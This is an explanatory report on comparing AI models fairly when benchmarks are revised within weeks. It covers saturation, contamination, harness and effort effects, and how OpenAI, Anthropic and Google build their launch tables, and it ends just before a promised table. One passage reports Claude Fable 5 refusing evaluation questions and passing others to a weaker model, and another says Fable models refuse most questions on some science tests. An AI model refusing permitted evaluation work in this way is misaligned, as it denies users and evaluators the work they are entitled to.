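# Whether AI Capability Gains Can Be Compared Fairly When Benchmarks Change Within Weeks

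## What does it take to compare two AI models fairly?

Developers claim that nearly every new AI model beats its predecessor or a rival, and most of these claims rest on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and the score is the share that a model answers correctly. As with a school exam, the comparison is fair only if every model takes the same test. In 2026 evaluators revised or replaced several leading benchmarks within weeks, so two scores reported under the same benchmark name often came from different tests.

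The Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, shows how this can mislead. The index is a weighted average of several benchmarks. On 2 September 2026, a small, cheap model scored 59 on it (Artificial Analysis, *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash*, 2026). On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58. A reader comparing the two scores would conclude that the small model was slightly better.

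The small model was far behind Claude Opus 5.5. It scored 31 on the October version of the index, 27 points lower, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.8 Flash vs Qwen3.5 4B*. Artificial Analysis' version history lists five revisions between the two dates, which together changed or removed all nine tests behind the September score. That score, 59, was not a top score in September either. One day earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) had measured 66 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) put Gemini 3.8 Flash in tenth place.

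### The terms

A benchmark version is one dated edition of a benchmark. Terminal-Bench, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, had 89 tasks in version 2.1 and has 66 in version 4.0. At the start of September, the best score Artificial Analysis had seen on version 2.1 was 91%. In late October, the top score on version 4.0 was 67%. Headlines usually omit the version number, so readers cannot tell which version a score comes from.

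A baseline is the earlier or rival model whose score is compared with a new model's. When Artificial Analysis reported a 3-point gain for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the baseline was Gemini 3.7 Flash, which scored 56 on the same version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.7 Flash vs Gemma 4 12B*.

The harness, sometimes called a scaffold, is the software around a model during a test. It supplies the prompts and tools, controls how much of the earlier work the model still sees, and sets the limits at which an attempt ends. On SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026).

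A model's score depends on its effort setting, the amount of computation it may spend on each answer, so the model's name alone does not identify what an evaluator tested. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the October index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost about ten times as much per task. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 59 in September at high effort and 52 at low effort.

A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, set two conditions for saturation: the scores of the best models (by default the top five) lie within chance error of each other, and they are near the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation, since a better model may still pull ahead later. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed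 GPQA Diamond from the index on 4 September because it was saturated.

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers. If a question appeared there with its solution, the model may simply reproduce the solution, and its score then overstates how well it can answer new questions. Evaluators try to prevent this with held-out tests, whose questions or answers they keep from the public and from developers. Such tests made up 60% of the October index.

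### Three questions

Claims about AI progress often conflate three questions: which model is better today, by how much, and how fast the best models are improving. Each question needs different evidence, and the sections below examine each one.

Saying which model is better today requires only a ranking, so it does not matter if the scale stretches or shrinks as long as the better model still comes out on top. But "better" here means better on a particular mix of tasks that someone chose. Claude Opus 5.5 led the October index overall but led only three of its nine tests. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, it scored 61%, against 72% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was one point behind it overall. Giving physics more weight would have reversed their order.

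Measuring how much better one model is than another also requires a scale with equal units, on which a five-point gap means the same wherever it occurs. Few benchmarks have one. A rise from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of a model's errors, whereas a rise from 90% to 95% removes half of them. Composite scores are harder still to compare because they combine different units. The published weights for the November version of the Intelligence Index imply that a model can gain one point by answering 100 more of the 1,000 questions in HLE-Diamond, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It can also gain one by completing about seven more of Terminal-Bench's 66 tasks, or by raising its rating on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, by about 133 Elo points (Elo is a rating, borrowed from chess, that rises as a player wins more head-to-head comparisons). There is no obvious reason why these three should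 amount to the same gain in capability.

The size of the gap between two models also changes with the benchmark version. At the start of September, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at maximum effort, led Gemini 3.8 Flash by 2 points, 61 to 59. On a version from later that month, it led by 6 points, 47 to 41, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.8 Flash vs GPT-5.6 Sol*.

The pace of improvement is the most demanding of the three, since it needs a scale that stays the same over time. The top score on the Intelligence Index fell from 66 on 1 September to 58 on 27 October because the test had become harder, so the drop doesn't show that the most capable models got worse. Artificial Analysis evidently saw this problem, because on the day it launched the October version it also launched a separate Progress Index, intended to track capability on one continuous scale.

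The research group Epoch AI has an older scale for the same purpose, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It infers each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models tested on several benchmarks. The index has no maximum, so it cannot saturate as a percentage score can, but Epoch cautions that its values do not rise linearly with accuracy on any benchmark.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

A comparison between two models is fair if both face the same tasks in a comparable setup, both had an equal chance to prepare, the rival is current, and the evaluator states the uncertainty.

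Two scores can come from the same version of a benchmark without covering the same tasks. As Epoch AI notes, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, another programming test, when it evaluated two of its models, because the rest would not run on its infrastructure. The setup must also be comparable, including the harness, the effort setting and smaller details such as the wording of the prompt. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 59, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.6, but the other two models were running below their highest effort setting.

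Baseline models go out of date quickly. Claude Opus 5.5 led the index in late October, but by 5 December Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*. Less than three months after Gemini 3.8 Flash was released, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.8 Flash (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* marked it as deprecated and suggested a newer Google model.

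Uncertainty matters because a test is a sample of tasks, and a model may do better or worse on another sample or on another day. The usual measure of uncertainty is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score. For a share *p* of correct answers on *n* questions, it is about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A model that answers three quarters of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions correctly has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a 2-point lead on that test is weak evidence that the leading model is better. Ratings are also uncertain. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 led Claude Opus 5 by 1,853 to 1,824 on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, but their ranges of uncertainty overlapped.

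Equal preparation is the condition that evaluators most often leave out. Developers train some models on tasks much like those in a benchmark and give others almost no such training, so a high score may partly reflect familiarity with the kind of question. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tried to remove this advantage by giving every model some practice before the test. Their method first trains the model on a single question with its answer to teach it the format. The model then practises on the benchmark's questions without the answers and gets a reward whenever its answer matches the majority answer from its own attempts.

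They applied this to a small mathematical model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and to several versions that other researchers had trained further for reasoning. In the published results, those versions beat the original by 27 percentage points on average. After all the models had practised, the gap nearly disappeared, although the versions that had learned from the outputs of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept a lead. Because the models had practised on the test questions themselves, Wang and Heckel also split a benchmark in two, and the models did about as well on the half they had not practised on. A more serious limit is that the method changes the model itself, which outsiders generally cannot do with the leading closed models. It also measures what a model could do after practice, while most users use the model as released.

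### When the conditions conflict

Running every model in the same harness makes their setups comparable, but it can still favour one model if the harness suits that model better. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a study of agents that carry out AI research, shows this on a small scale. It compares three models in Claude Code, a harness Anthropic built for its own models. When the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 Code ran in its own developer's harness instead, its average score over three runs rose by 0.055. GPT-5.5 gained 0.019 when it ran in its own developer's harness.

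In *Beyond Final Scores*, the three models ranked in the same order in every harness. But *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which covers 66 configurations over several benchmarks, reports that model rankings and the best harness for a given model change with the setting. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models and seven harnesses. Choosing a harness for each model gave better results than using one harness for all, in all 20 repetitions on tasks not used to make the choice. Because *Beyond Final Scores* compared only three models, it probably shows that a ranking can hold across harnesses when the models are far enough apart in performance, and little about models that perform similarly.

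OpenAI distinguishes two kinds of comparison that support different claims. A controlled comparison holds the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and uses a shared harness, or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance. It supports the claim that one system outperforms another under that setup. Strong elicitation gives each system the best setup that a capable user would reasonably choose, and supports a claim about what the system can do at its best. Epoch AI makes a similar distinction, and warns that tuning a harness for each model risks tuning it to the test. Both methods are legitimate, but it is misleading to compare one model's score from a controlled comparison with its rival's score under strong elicitation.

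### Who measures

The fairness of a comparison depends largely on who runs the test, and four kinds of organisation do so. Developers publish scores when they launch a model, and they know best how to get good results from it. Their tables often combine scores from several sources. For its *Gemini 3.5 Flash model evaluation*, for example, Google computed its own scores on SWE-bench Pro with an internal version of its harness and took other results from public leaderboards.

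Testing firms such as Artificial Analysis run many developers' models under one protocol, usually within days of release and sometimes before it. Anthropic, for example, gave Artificial Analysis early access to Claude Fable 5.1. Research groups also test models. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and reports each result with its standard error. METR estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human, and calls this the model's time horizon. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute focus on dangerous abilities and safeguards. All these outside testers depend largely on developers for access to models before release.

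## Why are benchmarks replaced so soon?

Benchmarks are replaced because of saturation, contamination, or errors in the questions or answer keys. They tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. These problems often occur together. Errors can make scores level off early, and contamination can then raise them again without any gain in ability.

### How each problem spoils a comparison

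A question helps rank models only if some solve it and others fail. As models improve, they all solve more of the questions, until the ranking depends on the last few. If every leading model solves the same 190 questions on a 200-question test, their order depends on the other ten, and one lucky guess adds half a percentage point. METR's time horizons have a similar ceiling, covered in a later section.

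Contamination usually starts when someone posts the questions online, often with solutions. Other people copy and discuss them, and developers collect those pages as training data. Many benchmarks are at risk from the start because their makers reused public material. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters* reports that 38% of benchmarks reuse earlier benchmarks or exams.

Errors in an answer key do the most harm near the top of the scale. Suppose a test has 100 questions and the key is wrong for five of them. A model that answers every question correctly scores 95, and each point above that requires a model to match one of the key's errors. A model can do this by luck, by making the same mistake as the person who wrote the question, or by having memorised the key. A model that had memorised the whole key would score 100.

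The same five errors matter little when scores are lower. If two models can solve 60% and 70% of such questions, and neither ever matches an incorrect answer in the key, they score about 57% and 66.5%. The 10-point gap shrinks to 9.5 and the order stays the same. An unchanged benchmark can therefore work well for a year or two and then fail as scores rise. Stanford (2025) warns that flawed benchmarks can rank weaker models above better ones, which may lead developers who rely on the scores to put money and research effort into the wrong models.

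### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, shows how these problems combine. Each task comes from a real issue in an open-source project. The model receives the issue's description and the code from before the fix, and it solves the task if its changed code passes hidden tests. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and removed the faulty ones they found. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set and advised other developers to do the same, for reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

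Progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were the cause, OpenAI took 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In most of the faulty tasks, the tests required details that were missing from the description. For example, one task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Other tests checked for features that the description left out.

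OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so the figure of 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Still, about 82 of the 500 tasks were faulty, even if all the rest were sound. A model that couldn't guess the hidden requirements would then reach at most about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time.

A contaminated model can get past that limit. OpenAI had GPT-5 probe three other models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) for details of the tasks, with up to 15 rounds of questions per task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not specify. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned that parameter and roughly which release of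 the software had introduced it. So a model that has seen a project's later history can pass a faulty test that a better programmer without that knowledge would fail.

OpenAI sells coding models, so it has an interest in which coding tests people use, but it published examples that others can check. It recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI probed that benchmark for contamination and found some there too, but the cases were rarer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

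### FrontierMath Tier 4 and Humanity's Last Exam

FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, went from almost unsolved to saturated in 14 months. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in March 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI then declared the test saturated, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

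Contamination is an obvious suspicion because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to part of it. OpenAI had 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems behind the earlier scores, along with their solutions, and Epoch AI held out the other 20. If this access had inflated the scores of OpenAI's models, they should have done better on the 28. Instead, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the held-out ones, though Epoch AI did not consider the difference statistically significant. GPT-6 Astra's result gives even less reason to suspect contamination. Its score of 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems in the current version, so it failed at most one of the problems that OpenAI has never had.

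Errors distorted the scores more. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. The corrected version followed on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrected and 7 deleted problems in Tier 4, which implies that 19 of the original 50 were faulty. If all 19 errors caused correct answers to be marked wrong, someone who solved every problem correctly would have scored only about 62% on the first version. In that case, GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was a better result than it looked, and part of the later jump to 97.6% came from the corrections.

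Epoch AI has already introduced a much harder test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) describes 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. To solve one, a model must prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Since the solutions are unknown, there is no answer key to leak or get wrong, although useful ideas may already be in the published literature. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the four other models solved none. The test leaves plenty of room for progress, but it can't yet rank the four models that solved nothing.

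Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, has lasted longer. In January 2025, Phan and colleagues, who introduced the test, reported a best score of 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, though part of the rise may come from the model's use of tools during the test. That score seems to leave room for improvement, yet the makers have already issued a refined version, HLE-Diamond. Makers may thus revise a benchmark well before it saturates.

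### How common is saturation?

Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks, which they found mainly in developers' reports and widely cited papers. Their saturation index compares the gap between the best score, *s*₁, and the fifth-best, *s*₅, with the chance error in that gap:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / standard error of the difference

index = exp(−*R*²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with chance error, and close to 0 when it is large. On this index, 0.7 or more is high saturation and 0.9 or more is very high. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

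That count depends a lot on how the study calculates chance error. It uses the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. Suppose a test has 400 questions, and the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 85%. By the study's method the index is about 0.79, which is high. With the usual standard error it would be about 0.01, because a five-point gap on 400 questions is roughly twice the chance error. Switching to the usual method barely changed the order of the benchmarks from least to most saturated (the correlation was 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same category, out of five. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

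The index also depends little on how high the scores are. On FrontierMath Erdős, one model solved two problems and four models solved none. The formula gives about 0.78, or high saturation, although the test is almost entirely unsolved. This is stagnation by the paper's definition, and the 29 benchmarks it covers may include similar cases.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated: 54.5% of those more than five years old were, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own. When Akhtar and colleagues put all the factors into one regression, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because of the formula: more questions reduce chance error, which lowers the index for the same gap. Adding questions is still useful, because a larger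 test can separate models that a smaller one cannot.

The most surprising finding is that private benchmarks were as saturated as public ones. The paper concludes that keeping questions secret does not prevent saturation, but it compared only 4 private benchmarks with 56 public ones, which is too few to show that secrecy makes no difference. If private benchmarks actually saturated half as often as public ones, at a rate of 25% instead of 50%, a sample of four would still include two or more saturated benchmarks about a quarter of the time, and the two groups would look alike.

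The conclusion may still be right, for a simpler reason. Models can get better at solving the problems even when secrecy stops them from memorising the answers. FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated even though it was almost entirely private. If the questions are sound, saturation is good news about the models, as the paper points out.

Careful design may only delay saturation. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of the same age. Akhtar and colleagues cite the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles as a test that had long resisted saturation, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* now reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later edition.

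### Checking the benchmarks themselves

In *Benchmark Health Index*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how useful each benchmark still is. They collected scores on 158 benchmarks from the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. Their index combines three components with nearly equal weights. Discrimination measures how far apart the models' scores are. Anti-saturation measures how much room for improvement remains. Impact measures how many models have a reported score on the benchmark, with more weight given to more capable models.

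Humanity's Last Exam came first, with 0.68 out of 1. As a check on the measure, seven benchmarks widely regarded as saturated were compared with five that developers still use for leading models. The saturated group averaged 0.225 and the active group 0.605. This is a modest test, since almost any sensible measure would separate such clear cases.

Popularity can also keep a saturated benchmark highly ranked. AIME 2025, a set of school mathematics competition problems, scored only 0.12 for anti-saturation but ranked 16th of 158, partly because 61 models had reported a score on it. Zhu and colleagues also pool successive editions of some benchmarks, assuming that their difficulty stayed the same. The autumn revisions of the Intelligence Index show that this assumption can be badly wrong.

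The index doesn't measure how long benchmarks last. Its only forecast is a straight-line projection of a benchmark's average score 30 days ahead, which makes up a fifth of the anti-saturation component. That may help someone choose a test this month, but it gives little idea of whether the test will still work in a year.

None of these statistics can reveal a wrong answer key; someone has to examine the benchmark itself. In October 2026 Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, a programme that audits benchmark quality (Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Two weeks later, it had graded one more benchmark as Verified and three as Flawed, and lacked the information to reach a verdict on another four (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate how common flaws are, but even a specialist group could not judge half of them.

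### Can a saturated benchmark still be useful?

When a benchmark is saturated, its scores no longer separate the top models, but they may still differ in how they solve its tasks. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests this idea with transcripts, which record a model's reasoning, messages and tool use during a task. For example, two models can both fix a bug, but one may find the cause at once while the other tries several wrong ideas first.

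The researchers simulated saturation with past models and benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. They grouped the models by half-year of release and used each group to make predictions about the next. A task counted as easy if the three best models in the earlier group all solved it, and as hard otherwise. The researchers then tried to predict how well the newer models would do on the hard tasks, using only transcripts of easy tasks that those models had solved. They measured performance on the hard tasks with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the models' ability and the tasks' difficulty together.

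Pairwise judging worked best of the four methods the researchers tried. A language model reads two transcripts and judges which shows more ability, and the researchers convert many such judgements into an ability estimate. Across 16 new models, the average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the earlier group.

| Field | Squared error, baseline prediction | Squared error, pairwise judging |
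|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| All four | 1.37 | 0.26 |

The improvement was statistically significant in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or mathematics. The headline 5.3-fold reduction sounds larger than it is because it measures squared errors. The typical error fell by a little more than half, from about 1.2 units of ability to about 0.5. The baseline was also easy to beat, since it assumed that new models would be no better on average than those of six months earlier. A baseline that allowed for the usual rate of progress would have been harder to beat.

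Pairwise judging, which rates new models by comparing them with older ones, was much less accurate for models that reason at length before answering. The first such models in the study were released in early 2025, and the method underestimated their mathematical ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Its average squared error was 6.20 for these models and 0.24 for ordinary models from the same period. Hiding the reasoning from the judge reduced the error only to 3.37. Pairwise judging is thus least reliable when models change most, which is also when old benchmarks are likely to saturate quickly.

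Another obstacle is that developers of closed models usually don't release the full reasoning. When the researchers removed the reasoning from coding transcripts, the squared error rose from 0.18 to 0.62. But in a separate test on coding tasks with the reasoning hidden, pairwise judging still beat the baseline for all six closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

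## Which rival models do developers compare against, and are the figures current?

When a developer launches a model, the announcement usually includes a results table, with tests in the rows and the new model and a few rivals in the columns. The developer chooses the tests, the rivals, and how to run its own model. It can copy a rival's score from the rival's own report, take it from a public leaderboard, or run the rival's model itself. Many tables combine scores obtained in all three ways.

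### Copied, looked up or run again

Developers commonly copy rivals' published scores, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* describes a typical rule for doing so. By default, Google took each rival's score from its developer's report, using the highest reasoning setting with a published result. Google ran a rival itself only where it found neither a developer's figure nor an official leaderboard score, for example on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

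A score copied from a rival developer's published results usually favors the rival, because the rival chose to publish it. On simple tests, copied scores are also fairly accurate. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond itself and compared its results with developers' figures. It measured 84.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with Google's 86.4%, and 51.3% for Mistral Large, compared with Mistral's 48.6%. Neither gap was larger than one standard error. But Epoch AI included only one model per developer, and developers have little freedom in how they run a multiple-choice test.

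Copying works less well when the rival's developer has altered the test or later corrects its report. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and two days later corrected the effort setting behind the model's best Vending-Bench result from maximum to high. Launch tables may change too. The software company Vellum reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 42.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, citing OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI lists 44.5%. Either OpenAI revised the number or Vellum copied it wrongly, and a reader who sees only one of the two pages can't tell that they differ.

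A leaderboard run by a benchmark's makers tests every model the same way, but new models may be missing for weeks. A developer that relies on the leaderboard must leave those models' cells blank in its comparison table.

A developer that runs a rival's model itself can fill in missing scores and ensure that both models face the same version of the test. But it also chooses the rival's settings, and has little reason to look hard for the best ones. The rival's safeguards can also interfere with testing. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several outside organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, because it refused some questions and passed others to a weaker model under the same name. Refusals cut its score on GPQA from 93.18% to 55.56%. The lower score fairly describes what a user would have got, though it is a poor measure of the model's scientific knowledge.

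### OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a 40-row table comparing it with OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol, three Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5.1, Fable 5 and Opus 5) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rivals were up to date, since Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had both come out in the first days of that month.

Many cells are blank, though. Fable 5.1 has a score in 17 of the 40 rows and Gemini 3.8 Flash in eight. Thirteen rows have no score for any other company's model. Astra leads in 21 of the remaining 27, ties in one and trails in five.

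OpenAI's footnotes show how differently it obtained the scores within this one table:

| Test | Source of the rival scores | Difference in conditions |
|---|---|---|
| BenchCAD (computer-aided design) | Tied to Anthropic's system card | The Claude scores reflect three changes to the test |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | The benchmark's makers, on the official leaderboard | Official settings, without Anthropic's changes to the tasks and grading |
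| HealthBench Professional (medicine) | OpenAI's own runs of the Claude models | GPT-5.4 graded the answers; Opus 5 stepped in when Fable 5.1 refused |
| ExploitGym (attacking known software flaws) | Mythos, a version of Fable with fewer safeguards | OpenAI lifted the six-hour limit for its own models |

OpenAI thus kept Anthropic's changes to one test and rejected them on another. The reason was probably practical, since the official leaderboard had an unmodified OSWorld 2.0 score only for Opus 5. The cell for Fable 5.1 is blank.

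The HealthBench Professional row shows how a re-run can go wrong. Fable 5.1 scored 58.1%, below the older Fable 5's 60.9%. Some of Fable 5.1's answers came from its fallback model, Opus 5, which scored 56.4% on its own, so the fallback may explain part of the drop. An OpenAI model graded the answers, which doesn't prove bias, but a grader from neither company would have been more convincing.

The ExploitGym row lists Mythos's scores under the Fable heading. According to Vellum, Anthropic restricts Mythos to vetted organisations, so most readers could not use it. The substitution makes sense for comparing raw ability, but not for choosing a product.

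The most understated baseline was for OpenAI's own model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of recent software flaws, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%, a sevenfold gain. According to a footnote, Sol repeatedly hit a 300-turn limit, and it scored 11.5% in a run where it hit fewer limits. Against that score, the gain is about 3.4-fold. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the higher score, but it put the lower one in the table.

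On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, OpenAI lists 99.9% for Astra, 30.2% for Opus 5 and 7.8% for Sol. The two lower scores match results that *Claude Debuts Another Opus* had already reported, at high effort for Opus 5 and maximum effort for Sol. For Astra, OpenAI used a harness with two changed settings. The website Noze points out that Astra scored 63% in the benchmark's own measurement. Astra's lead over Opus 5 is 70 points using OpenAI's figure and 33 using the benchmark's.

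Some strong competitors are missing from the table. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, Astra scored 91.5% and the runner-up in the table, Opus 5, scored 90.8%. The table has no column for the Chinese model Kimi K3, which was already public in August and had a reported score of 91.2%. On the coding test DeepSWE v1.1, Astra leads the table with 74.1%, although Meta had reported 75.4%, according to Vellum.

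OpenAI says it left the Fable models out of three science tests because they refuse most of the questions. That does not explain why Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also have no scores on those tests.

Still, OpenAI's table includes tests that Astra lost. With tools, Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, against 65.0% for Fable 5.1. It also came fourth of the six models on the Intelligence Index, the only broad composite in the table run by an outside evaluator. Readers could use these results to question OpenAI's description of Astra as the world's most intelligent model.

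### Anthropic's table for Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic's table is much smaller. According to Latent Space's *Claude Fable/Mythos 5.1*, the table compares Fable 5.1 with Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on seven evaluations, and Fable 5.1 leads in every row. Fable 5 dated from June, and the other two were public by August.

Only one of these models comes from another company. None comes from Google, which had few competitive high-end models at the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash was not out yet, and Google's latest larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, dated from February. Fable 5.1 also led the Intelligence Index then, so no omitted model ranked higher on that measure.

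The choice of benchmarks matters more. On DeepSWE v1.1, OpenAI's table puts Fable 5.1 last of six models with 67.4%, below Opus 5 (73.7%) and its predecessor Fable 5 (69.9%). If Anthropic had included that benchmark with those figures, it could not have shown its new model ahead on every benchmark.

One test, Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, appears in both companies' tables. It measures whether a model can plan and carry out a scientific investigation. Vellum reproduces Anthropic's figures, which makes it possible to set them beside OpenAI's:

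| Model | Anthropic's table | OpenAI's table |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52.6% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 24.7% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.4% | 22.4% |

Two scores are identical in Anthropic's and OpenAI's tables, so the companies probably share a source for them. The other two differ, and OpenAI's footnotes don't explain why. Fable 5 scores higher than Sol in Anthropic's table but lower in OpenAI's. The standard error is 3.5 to 4.5 points per model, so neither ranking is strong evidence that one model is better. Fable 5.1 leads by more than 20 points in both tables, which is far too much for such differences to matter.

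### Google's table for Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*) and opened it to everyone on 13 October. Until then, only selected users had access. Boero (2026), in *Google lance Gemini 4 Argon, une IA qui bat GPT-6 Astra*, pointed out that Google's own measurements put the model ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on several tests at a time when almost nobody could use it.

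One outside evaluator, Artificial Analysis, did have access. Its *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, gave Argon 53 on the Intelligence Index, the same score as Astra. The tie supports a claim that Google had caught up with OpenAI, but not that it had moved ahead.

Google's October table compares Argon with Astra, a Claude Opus model and a Claude Fable model across 19 rows. The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an audit by an AI-run website, found Argon ahead in 13 rows, tied in one and behind in five. Google itself ran Argon for ten of the rows. Actu Alt Plus' *Gemini 4 Argon benchmark* (2026) counted 14 wins, probably because it included the tie, and noted that Opus 5.5 still had the best coding average.

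The rivals' names appear only in an image, so a text search of the announcement finds none of them. Anthropic also published its table for Fable 5 as an image. Publishing comparisons as images makes old ones harder to find and check.

Two notable models are missing from Google's table. According to The Stochastic Parrot, Claude Sonnet 5.5 came second to Argon on the Vals Index, an outside composite, scoring 67.04 to Argon's 68.90. Including it would have narrowed Argon's lead without ending it. GPT-6.1 Sol was one point behind Argon on the Intelligence Index and cost little more than a third as much per task, even after Google's launch discount on Argon. A buyer might have cared more about that comparison than about any in the table.

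Google's rivals were current in October, but Artificial Analysis has since marked GPT-6 Astra as deprecated.

### What a missing score means

A blank cell may sometimes hide a bad result, but there are also ordinary explanations. The test may be saturated, a rival model may refuse the questions, or nobody may have run the test yet. Testing can also be expensive. One evaluation on ARC-AGI-3 cost $20,700 for Opus 5 and $25,100 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. A developer may also compare models within a price range. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), for instance, compares that cheap, fast model with Claude Sonnet 5, which is cheaper than Anthropic's Opus.

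Strategic omission is harder to prove, because a blank looks the same whether the developer disliked the result or never ran the test.

*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) shows how much this can obscure. Agarwal and Jain, who work at an Indian government agency, wanted to know how far Indian models trail the best in the world. In August 2026 they collected published scores for Indian models, four leading models (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max) and a group of mid-sized ones. They ran no tests themselves.

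The strongest Indian results came from Sarvam AI's model Sarvam-105B. The table shows its scores beside the best from the leading group and those of Inkling, a mid-sized model. All figures are percentages.

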